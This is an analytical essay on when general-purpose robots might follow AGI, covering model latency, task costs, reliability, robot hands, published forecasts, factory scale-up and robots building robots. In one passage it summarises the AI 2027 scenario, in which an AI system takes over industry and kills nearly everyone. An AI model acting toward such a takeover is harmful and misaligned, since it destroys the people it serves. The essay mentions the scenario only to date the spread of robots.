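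People couldn't send 83 commands a second either. Read puts the fastest human reflexes at about 25 milliseconds and quick eye movements at about 200, while robot controllers typically respond within one. The operator of a legged robot leaves balance to onboard software, and a general model can do the same. It is fairer to compare the models with how often a person can react to what they see, perhaps five times a second. By that standard, the models were 12 to 25 times too slow. A cup that falls from a 90-centimetre worktop reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, which is long enough for a person to grab at it once but too short for the models to react.

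Delay matters less for most work with a fixed arm, because a plate stays where it is while the model computes. Berman and colleagues already consider such arms plausible for laboratories and light manufacturing. The delay still reduces output. *Introducing phail*, which presents a test of robot policies on moving items from one container to another, reports that human hands move 1,331 items an hour, or one every 2.7 seconds. If a general model needed four commands per item, generating those commands would take 10 to 20 seconds, not counting the arm's movement.

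### Cost per completed task

On RoboDojo-RC's real robots, the best general model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in fees for the model, according to Playground. Most of that pays for failures. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, then with $C$ at $115 and $p$ at 0.1, each attempt costs about $11.50 and lasts three minutes. Playground's projections for November 2027 follow from the same formula, because Playground assumes that the model will fail less often but be no faster or cheaper otherwise.

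| Pace of progress | Share of the hardest tasks finished | Time per completed task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | One in ten | 30 min | $115 |
| After a year at the two-year pace | About a quarter | 12 min | $46 |
| After a year at the pace since September | About nine in ten | 3 min | $12 |

The last row depends on a trend that rests mainly on two model releases. Even if that row proves correct, the model's fees would be high for ordinary work. Three minutes of a person's time costs $1 at $20 an hour, and the person would often finish sooner. The price per attempt would have to fall more than tenfold to compete, which may well happen, but better success rates alone wouldn't be enough. These fees also partly support Read's objection, because a teleoperation test leaves out the cost of the intelligence that makes up for a poor gripper.

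### Small models on the robot

Engineers can reduce both the delay and the fees by using the general model only for planning and a small model on the robot for the rest of the control. Figure's balance controller shows how small and fast the lowest layer of control can be.

The small model has to learn its skills from somewhere, and a general model could teach it. In distillation, engineers train a small model to reproduce what a large one does. Let $a_T(o)$ be the movement that the large model chose after observing $o$, and $\pi_\theta(o)$ the small model's choice. Training adjusts the small model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

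$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a_T(o)\big\rVert^2$$

averaged over recordings of attempts that succeeded. The large model can be slow, because a simulator can pause while it thinks, and it can fail often, because engineers can discard the failures. Berman and colleagues suggest that general models may already be useful as a source of robot training data for this reason.

The fees would also matter much less. At $115 per success, a thousand successful recordings on real robots would cost $115,000. A company that trained a policy on those recordings and copied it to 10,000 robots would pay $11.50 per robot.

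Distillation has two drawbacks for a generalist robot. The small model learns only the kinds of task in its recordings, so unusual requests still have to go to the large model, which is slower and more expensive to run. The large model also can't demonstrate every task. Pausing a simulator gives it time to think, but doesn't help with tasks whose physics the simulator gets wrong. On a real robot, it can't demonstrate tasks that require reacting faster than it can think, so it could teach the robot to unload a dishwasher but hardly to catch a falling plate.

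### Reliability over many steps

A robot that succeeds at 99% of its individual steps sounds reliable. If a chore has 20 such steps and none can go wrong, it succeeds

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

of the time, so it fails on almost one day in five. To complete the chore 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.95% of the time, which allows one failure in 2,000.

Noticing mistakes helps more than that calculation suggests. If the robot detects 90% of its failed steps and can retry each of those once, its success rate rises from 99% to about 99.9% per step, and from 82% to 98% for the whole chore. General models are fairly good at spotting a missed grasp, so they may help even when a different system controls the arm. Retrying doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as breaking a glass.

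Long chores are also difficult because robot policies can remember only a limited amount of what they have already done, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*. The article contrasts this with people, who can paint a room or put a bed together over several hours. Holson's newer set of challenges includes two that he calls long-horizon, taking out the trash and frying an egg, and neither takes more than five minutes.

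Buyers care about how often someone has to step in. The picking test therefore reports the average time between failures or requests for help. The argument for this measure is that a robot that needs rescuing every few minutes saves no labour, because someone has to watch it.

### Epoch's review of 2026, and what has changed since

For Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks in February. They judged reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and excluded scripted and human-operated robots.

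| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | Picking varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
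| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots that mainly travel are ahead of those that handle things because small errors matter less in travel. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking is the exception among handling tasks, with reliability above 99%, because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Robots have hardly begun to assemble furniture. The best demonstration used one type of plank, and a person put in all the screws.

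Rivière and Denain consider transfer a bigger obstacle than speed. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. That is only 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so a factory would still need several robots to match one worker. Slowness matters less in homes, where a robot can take all afternoon to do the laundry while its owner is out.

Most of the progress since then has been in transfer and precision. Helix 2.5's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes was a much broader test of transfer than any in the review, but the policy completed only 56% of its attempts. GEN-1's phone packing and ENPIRE's pin insertion are advances in precision, though neither involved threading cables through a cramped PC case. None of these results clearly brings a household task to pilot deployment.

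The review is more out of date on general models. Rivière and Denain expected these models to handle the reasoning, such as deciding where objects belong, while other software moved the robot. Seven months later, Astra was also controlling the robot's arms.

Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This result is much bleaker than Figure's 56% but does not contradict it, since Figure chose its own three chores, and a generalist robot would have to do well on tasks that somebody else picked.

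### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows that robots can spread widely without AGI. Its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars show that robots can work safely among the public before AI matches people, but because they do only one job, they are not evidence against the claim that generalist robots need AGI.

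Waymo's experience also suggests that robots could take a long time to become reliable. In a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers driverless cars, recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99% (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). That step means cutting failures a hundredfold, and the remaining ones are the rarest and strangest. Cars also had advantages that household robots lack: factories already made durable ones, people could already drive them well, and the software had to avoid objects rather than handle them.

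Cotra draws a more hopeful lesson from self-driving cars. She thinks they were held back by their AI rather than their hardware, and that the same is true of humanoids. If so, better general AI could bring capable humanoids sooner. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. That failure fits her view, because it was more an error in interpreting the situation than in steering.

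A robot that can do its task may still be hard to deploy widely. Brooks argues that getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. Lee gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to be everywhere six years before the debate but were still not widespread when it took place. He suspects that repairs and thin profit margins held them back. More intelligence would not help very directly with either problem.

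### Human and robot hands

Robot hands are weaker than human hands and have a much poorer sense of touch. Inference Magazine takes the following figures from an article in Construction Physics, a newsletter about building and manufacturing.

| Hand | Load it can lift | Touch sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Average man's | 20 kg or more | About 17,000 |
| NASA's Robonaut 2 | 9 kg | Not given |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 4 kg | Not given |
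| A Unitree hand | Not given | 94 |

By this count, a human hand has about 180 times as many touch sensors as Unitree's. People can also feel the difference between textures that differ by only a few nanometres.

Factories mostly avoid the problem by using simpler tools than hands. Brooks writes that the standard tool is still the parallel-jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two flat fingers that move together and apart, and that no one has made jointed fingers with enough force, toughness and working life for industry. The other common tool is a suction cup, and online shops have changed their packaging to suit it, using soft mailing bags that are easy to pick up by suction. A generalist robot can rely much less on such changes, because it must also handle ordinary household objects, such as kitchen utensils, that won't be redesigned for it.

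Durability may matter as much as strength. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and that cut fingers heal, whereas a robot is worth little if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

### Force and the speed of robots

Poor control of force is one reason why robots handle things slowly. Most learned policies control position: they send the gripper to a point, and the motors push until it gets there. Roboticists have long had an alternative, which is to make the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target. The force is then

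$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x) - b\,v$$

where $x$ is the gripper's position, $v$ its velocity, and $k$ and $b$ the strengths of the imaginary spring and absorber. Suppose a policy misjudges the position of an egg by 4 millimetres. With a stiff spring of 5,000 newtons per metre, the gripper presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour. With a soft one of 250, it presses with a single newton.

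The hard part is knowing how soft the robot should be in each direction for each task. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that the classical methods require a lot of knowledge about the robot, the task and its surroundings.

Pulkit Agrawal of MIT explains that robots can get around this by moving slowly. A person could push a chair into place with a car if they drove gently enough. The energy in a collision grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving at a tenth of the speed hits with a hundredth of the energy. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas therefore moves nimbly across a floor but picks up car parts very slowly. A faster general model wouldn't change that unless it also controlled force better.

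### Brooks on dexterity

Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from the data that companies are collecting, however much they collect. The companies plan to repeat what worked for speech, images and language by training a neural network on a large amount of raw data. Brooks replies that those earlier successes did not use raw data. Speech recognition, for example, starts by cutting sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splitting them into frequency bands. Engineers developed much of that processing for telephone networks, after working out which parts of a signal a listener needs.

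Nobody has done the equivalent work for touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarises Brooks as saying that the sensors to record the right training data don't really exist yet. Video of hands at work doesn't record what the hands felt, and Brooks thinks dexterity depends on that. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

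The best evidence against Brooks comes from Holson, whose list of limits Brooks used. Holson had also proposed fifteen challenges for humanoids, many of which he chose because he thought they would require touch or fine force control. By December 2025 Physical Intelligence, the start-up behind π0, had published its attempts at them in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Its robots turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

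Brooks was probably wrong about how much vision could achieve, but he may still be right about the rest. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the Olympic tasks at around 52%. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and there was no sign that it could use other locks. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, was also surprised by how far position control alone could go. But she thinks even an internet-sized set of position-control data would probably not be enough, because people opening a bottle feel it pushing back.

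Robots may not need a humanlike sense of touch. Collier mentions the argument that a gripper might combine a crude pressure sensor with infrared, just as driverless cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than the human eye. Read suggests putting cameras in the fingertips. Many newer motors can also measure force without a separate sensor, because the current they draw is roughly proportional to the force they exert.

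### Designing better bodies

If some tasks do require better hands, AGI could still help by inventing them. Inference Magazine's article argues that this would take time however intelligent the AI was. It illustrates the work involved with projects that ARIA funds. One team is making an artificial skin from a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Others are working on artificial muscles, because electric motors get worse as they shrink, until they mostly produce heat. One such muscle contracts when current flows through it but still needs a very high voltage.

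An AI could propose materials and sensor layouts for all of these, and simulate many of them. But simulation is a poor way to find out whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use, and somebody has to make each prototype. Suppose each version takes two weeks to build and a month to test. Ten versions in a row then take more than a year, even if the AI designs each one instantly. A better designer might need only three versions, or test fifty at once, so intelligence would still save a lot of time, but even a single version would take about six weeks to build and test.

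Robots might eventually run these experiments themselves. Nvidia's ENPIRE is an early example, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, sees it as a preview of how a superintelligence might use robots to establish itself in the physical world. ENPIRE's agents changed only software, but to improve a robot hand in the same way, they would also have to manufacture one.

The history of walking robots supports Inference Magazine's view. Reinforcement learning in simulation taught humanoids to walk, but Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta that "the hardware was the enabler". He said earlier attempts had failed partly because robots with conventional motors broke whenever the policy made a mistake. The methods became practical only with the springier electric motors he helped develop, which came into use from about 2016.

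How much this delays generalist robots depends on how much work they are expected to do. Inference Magazine argues against forecasts that robots will take over all physical work, but accepts that better software on existing hardware would make some tasks worth automating. One of the LessWrong contributors goes further and argues that robots need expensive sensors and special grippers partly because their software is poor. If so, better control would lower the hardware requirements. This is plausible for tasks such as clearing tables or packing boxes, which people can already do by remotely operating today's robots. It is much less plausible for tasks that even a skilled operator can't do with those robots.

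## How soon capable robots would follow AGI

Forecasts of the delay between AGI and capable robots range from zero to half a century, partly because people are answering different questions. A laboratory could have a working generalist robot soon after AGI, but factories could still need decades to make enough of them to do much of the world's physical work. Research determines when the first robot works, while the number built after that depends on supplies of gears, motors and factory space.

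### Forecasts of little or no delay

In 2024, while leading AI work at the humanoid robot maker 1X, Eric Jang wrote that he expected AGI with and without a body to arrive "at roughly the same time". He argued that robotics and language-model teams share engineering problems. Both have to store and search enormous logs, build models that can estimate their own uncertainty, and predict what an action will do before taking it. He reasoned that if the teams face the same problems, they will solve them together, and he considered the hardware ready. He also pointed out that ChatGPT had seemed to arrive overnight.

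The two fields do share a kind of problem, but they could still solve it years apart. In Jang's own comparison, robotics teams have too much data and language-model teams have too little, because video from a robot's cameras takes up so much storage. Goldberg described a shortage of varied physical experience, which more hours of data from a robot guarding the same corridor would not relieve.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a different reason to expect hardly any delay. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects move, and learning on the job. He doesn't think hands are an obstacle either. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two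 rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and a factory built for machines could mount its tools directly on robot arms.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as a remote job. People already fly drones, drive undersea robots and perform surgery from a distance. If those jobs count, an AI that can do every remote job can operate machines by definition, and the argument doesn't apply to an AI that has mastered only law, accounts and software. If they don't count, the remaining jobs are weaker evidence that the AI could control a robot, because they don't require controlling movement in real time. An animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, and an engineer working remotely doesn't have to catch a part as it slips off the bench. Read's objection to teleoperation tests also applies to the split hook, since a human brain controls it.

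Binder also says that current systems are not close to AGI, so the disappointing robots of late 2026 don't count against him.

### Scenarios with a delay of a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated robotics as mainly a problem of algorithms in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if people had not solved it before AGI, companies could put vast numbers of automated AI researchers to work on it. He thought physical tests and the first production runs might delay robots by a few years at most. Unlike Binder's argument, this one would hold even if AGI were bad at controlling robots, as long as it could invent a system that controlled them well. The argument is weakest where research needs physical trials, because adding researchers cannot speed those up by much.

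The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit under Daniel Kokotajlo, has written out a similar view year by year. Around the release of its first scenario, Kokotajlo predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything" by about the end of 2027, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In one ending of the project's *AI 2027*, an AI system spends about three months of 2030 covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills nearly everyone in the middle of that year. To keep running afterward, it would need robots already operating the mines, power stations and chip plants it depends on. The scenario therefore implies roughly two and a half years between AI that is better than humans at everything and industry that runs without human labor.

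The same team's next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes what the team thinks should happen, and they say it is not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI progress pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and AI-assisted industry is allowed to grow only inside special economic zones that other countries monitor.

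Robots also arrive early in *AI 2040*. The countries limit growth in robot production to a factor of four a year, and the American cap is 80 million robots in 2032, several years before the pause. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo describes armies of robots building apartment buildings and governments limiting economic growth to one doubling a year. The scenario limits robots by treaty and assumes that the machines themselves work. A scenario also has to give every event a date, so the precision of its dates comes more from the format than from evidence.

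Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, expects physical automation to start after cognitive automation and to go more slowly at first, partly because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work and leaves far more records to learn from. It also argues that a company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid would need years to make millions of them. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms.

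Forethought describes three stages but doesn't date them. In the first, human workers wear cameras and microphones while an AI system tells them what to do, which could raise physical output about tenfold without any new robots. Robot factories come next, followed by molecular-scale machines. On this account, AGI would change physical work quickly even if robots were late.

### Brooks's case for decades

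Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people confuse the speed of research with the much slower spread of technology. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take far longer, such as neural networks, which took about sixty years.

A finished product takes decades more to spread. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically needs twenty years or longer, because some customers wait to see how it works out for others and some don't want to change how they work. Work on Unix began in 1969, but Microsoft didn't adopt Linux, its free descendant, until 2012. Machines spread even more slowly. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo, the clear American leader, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles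 in San Francisco. The technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity in the home and container shipping, each took more than fifty years of continuous deployment.

He also predicts that the dexterity of deployable humanoid robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and an affordable robot that can get around almost any American home to arrive no earlier than 2035. He now fears that even 2035 was optimistic, because no laboratory had demonstrated such a robot by the middle of 2026. He writes that the homes in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them. He has experience with real homes, where one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots.

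Brooks discounts some apparent successes because people are quietly helping. Waymo staff can tell a stuck car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. A food delivery robot involves at least three people per delivery: one loads it, the customer unloads it, and an operator stands by. The same caution applies to humanoid robots, since one that needs a person's help every ten minutes has shifted labour to someone else.

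His record is respectable, though he grades his own predictions, and it is easy to be right that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date when most things are late. He predicted that before 2032 no American city would have driverless taxis that pick riders up wherever they choose, even within a limited area. Waymo's service looks very much like a counterexample, and his defence relies on Waymo's use of remote staff.

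Brooks also gives calendar dates, not delays after AGI. He doesn't assume that AGI will arrive, and people did all the research in his precedents. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept everything he says about 2036 and still expect good robot hands in 2051. Automated researchers might greatly shorten the ten or twenty years of laboratory work he describes.

They would do less to shorten the decades he expects deployment to take. Unix already worked but lacked customers willing to rebuild their businesses around it. Binder replies that an AI worker would spread through the economy more like a skilled employee than a new machine, and that a few years of adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. That argument is persuasive for an AI that answers email, but less so for a robot, which somebody has to buy, install, insure and repair. The Stanford Emerging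 Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, complexity, energy use, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to wide use of humanoids, and a more intelligent controller would address only some of those.

| Forecast | Delay after AGI | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Jang | None | Robots and language models pose the same engineering problems |
| Binder | Little for control, then a few years to make tens of millions of robots | An AI that does every remote job can run machines |
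| *Situational Awareness* | A few years at most | Automated researchers solve the algorithms |
| AI Futures Project, 2027 scenario | About two and a half years to fully automated industry | Superintelligence directs the building |
| Forethought | Undated, but after cognitive automation | Physical work has less data and slower feedback |
| Brooks | Not tied to AGI; decades in any case | How long earlier technologies took |

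### Surveys and prediction markets

People often cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, as evidence that capable robots would follow AGI only after a very long delay. The researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The 69 years between those dates are not necessarily the time that robots would need to catch up.

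That reading is wrong, because both questions covered physical work. Both also asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. The wording of the questions must therefore explain at least part of the gap. Different researchers answered the two questions. Those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then the job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case probably led them to give later dates. The survey shows how unsettled researchers' expectations are, but it offers almost no evidence about robots in particular.

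The newer LEAP panel does separate thinking from physical work, and its experts' median date for AGI is 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, said 2047. So the researchers of 2023 expected machines to do every task, including physical ones, slightly before this panel expects them to do the non-physical ones. Here too, the definitions and the people differ too much for the dates to show whether capable robots would arrive later than AGI.

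Other forecasts combine robots with other AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that 2030 would most resemble a "moderate" scenario, in which AI finishes five-day coding tasks and helps run laboratories, and robots can find their way around homes and do basic jobs. Respondents could not forecast the software and the robots separately.

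Metaculus forecasters appear to expect useful robots before AGI. In July 2026, the site showed a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be on sale for $20,000 by 2030. Its date for "strong AGI" was 2033 as of January 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). If both forecasts are right, capable robots don't require AGI and will arrive before it. But learning a new task is much easier than doing it reliably in a stranger's kitchen. Metaculus also lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria as one reason for a higher probability, so some forecasters may be counting on a lenient resolution more than on a capable robot.

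Survey researchers could estimate the delay directly by asking the same people when AI will be able to do nearly all remote work, and how many years later robots will be able to do nearly all physical work. They would have to specify whether "able to do" means one demonstration or a product on sale.

### How fast factories could make robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly the world could make more robots once research has produced a good one, assuming that ordinary engineers and factory workers do the work. It starts from production in 2025.

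| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, it would reach about 75 million robots a year by 2031, but Denain and Rivière put little trust in it. The trend started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity, not for work. Four-legged robots are a more reliable guide, since companies buy them for inspection and security. Sales can level off when a market matures without its robots becoming more general, as has happened with robot arms. According to the consultancy Deloitte, sales of new industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021.

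Forecasts from banks cover a similar range, and none starts from the arrival of AGI. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls such market forecasts speculative and notes that much of the expected growth depends on falling costs.

A robot that could do most manual jobs would change demand overnight. To see what that might do, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. American production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 2.8 afterwards. In the cases most like robots, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. They suppose that such a shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is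 a factor of 2.52 a year. Three years later, yearly output would be between

$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9 \text{ million} \quad\text{and}\quad 200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 34 \text{ million}$$

They round this to 10 to 30 million, and then reduce it after examining what a factory needs.

The first delay is getting factory buildings ready. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and six to nine months is probably the best anyone could do in China. A new plant takes two years or more in most Western countries, where converting car factories is faster. A full refit takes six to ten months, and Ford needed eight to ten to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones. The amount of space needed is realistic. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory produces about 0.09 robots per square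 foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so about an eighth of its car-plant floor space would be enough.

Parts are the tighter limit, especially reducers, the sets of gears that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into a joint's slow, strong turn. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Supplies of cameras, batteries and bearings are nowhere near their limits. Making reducers requires micrometre precision but no clean rooms, so Chinese suppliers could expand production quickly, perhaps ten- to thirtyfold after a shock.

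Given both limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck and simple designs. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers used similar hands, each robot could need three times as many reducers. Factories could therefore make robots with the simplest hands fastest, but those robots are also the least general.

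These numbers are hard to reconcile with the *AI 2027* schedule, in which robots run all of industry by mid-2030. The schedule could be defended on the grounds that a superintelligence would manage the work far better than people do, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out. But a superintelligence would still start 2028 with the same supply of reducers and the same empty lots to build on.

### Robots that build robots

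Denain and Rivière also leave out the effect of robots making more robots, because it would matter only once a large number were already at work. After that, it could matter more than anything else. Today a company that builds twice as many factories needs twice as many workers, so the supply of workers limits how much it can expand. If robots could do all the work, output could go into building more robots, factories and mines.

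The speed of that loop depends on how much machinery it takes to make machinery. Let $K$ be the value of all the factories and equipment, and $V$ the value they add in a year. If the owners reinvest everything as they earn it, $K$ grows at the rate $V/K$, and the time to double is

$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{K}{V}$$

Forethought says American manufacturing had \$5.4 trillion of capital and \$2.6 trillion of added value in 2022 (it writes "billion", which must be a mistake). Its simpler calculation, $K/V$, gives about two years, and the formula above gives 1.4. Replacing worn-out machines would lengthen these times, and running factories overnight would shorten them. Forethought's final estimate is a year or less.

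Binder does the same kind of calculation in far more detail. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, including the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow using its own products. Output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he counts construction time. If the owners reinvested only half and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result, since they are a small part of the total.

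The two estimates agree, but they are not independent, because Forethought credits Binder with suggesting the approach. Both assume robots that can already do every job in the chain, including repairs in a cramped plant room, so they estimate how fast the loop runs, not when it begins. Growth is slower in Binder's model of the transition, where electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

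Forethought's other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about \$40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do the work of six, because it would work three shifts and be twice as productive as the average person. A robot costing \$100,000 would therefore earn \$240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of new factories and for cheap AI labour, Forethought again arrives at about a year.

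The factor of six is high, given how slow robots were in Epoch AI's February review. A robot that works three shifts at a third of human speed does the work of one person. It earns \$40,000 a year and takes two and a half years to repay its price, not counting the cost of a factory.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

If Bank of America is right about shipments in 2026, the world will end the year with around 100,000 humanoids. A billion would be about one for every eight people. Getting from one number to the other takes

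$$\log_2 \frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ doublings}$$

and the years this needs depend entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where that pace comes from | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoid production up to 2025 (Denain and Rivière) | 7 |
| 10 months | Production of four-legged robots (Denain and Rivière) | 11 |
| 1 year | Robots that build robots (Binder; Forethought) | 13 |
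| 2.2 years | Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket (Brooks) | 29 |
| 6 years | The latest doubling of all the world's robots (Forethought) | 80 |

The total number of Falcon 9 launches rose by 38% a year for eight years. Brooks had not foreseen growth that fast, and he considers the rate very high for any complex technology. If the number of robots grew at the same rate, it would still not reach a billion until the mid-2050s. Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060, which implies a doubling every 2.3 years, almost the same pace.

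A constant doubling time may be too cautious, since products get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought thinks that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of their growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every $n$ doublings, then thirteen of them take

$$\frac{1 - 2^{-13/n}}{1 - 2^{-1/n}} \text{ years}$$

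which is 6.5 years for $n = 5$, 4.6 for $n = 3$ and only 2 for $n = 1$. The last steps are hard to believe. With $n = 3$, the final half-billion robots appear in 23 days, and with $n = 1$ in about two hours. Forethought itself expects a floor of days or weeks, by analogy with animals: fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Tom Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss the case for weekly doublings. But a fruit fly starts from fruit and a robot factory starts from ore, and the quickest factory anyone has built took most of a year.

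The starting number is also debatable. Factories already contain several million robot arms, and if Isola is right that a general model could run existing machines over the internet, the count might start at 4 million, and eight doublings would be enough. But most of those arms are bolted to the floor and can work only on what somebody brings to them.

A more realistic path combines the slow start with the fast loop. Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, three years after good robots appear. If production then doubles every year, the total passes a billion in 2037 or early 2038, about ten years after the robots became useful. If production doubles every two years instead, the total passes a billion between 2041 and 2043. On the faster path, factories would be making nearly 700 million robots a year by the time the total reached a billion,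 almost eight times the number of vehicles the world now makes each year. Converting every car plant would supply only about 80 million robots a year, so robots would have to build most of the factories.

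## Where automation would stop if robots lagged behind

Suppose AI could do every job a person can do through a computer, while robots stayed about as capable as they were in late 2026. AI would write software, keep accounts and design buildings, but people would still lay bricks, cook meals and lift patients out of bed. Many people who lost office jobs would look for physical ones. The economy's output and bricklayers' wages would depend on how much of today's work is physical and how much the rest of the economy relies on that work.

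### How much work is physical

Estimates for the United States run from about 30% to 44%. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) collected several of them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sorted occupations into two groups and placed 62.4% of workers in the cognitive one (management, professional, sales and office jobs).

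| What counts as physical | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who need to use their feet or legs, 2023 | 29.6% | Kording and Marinescu |
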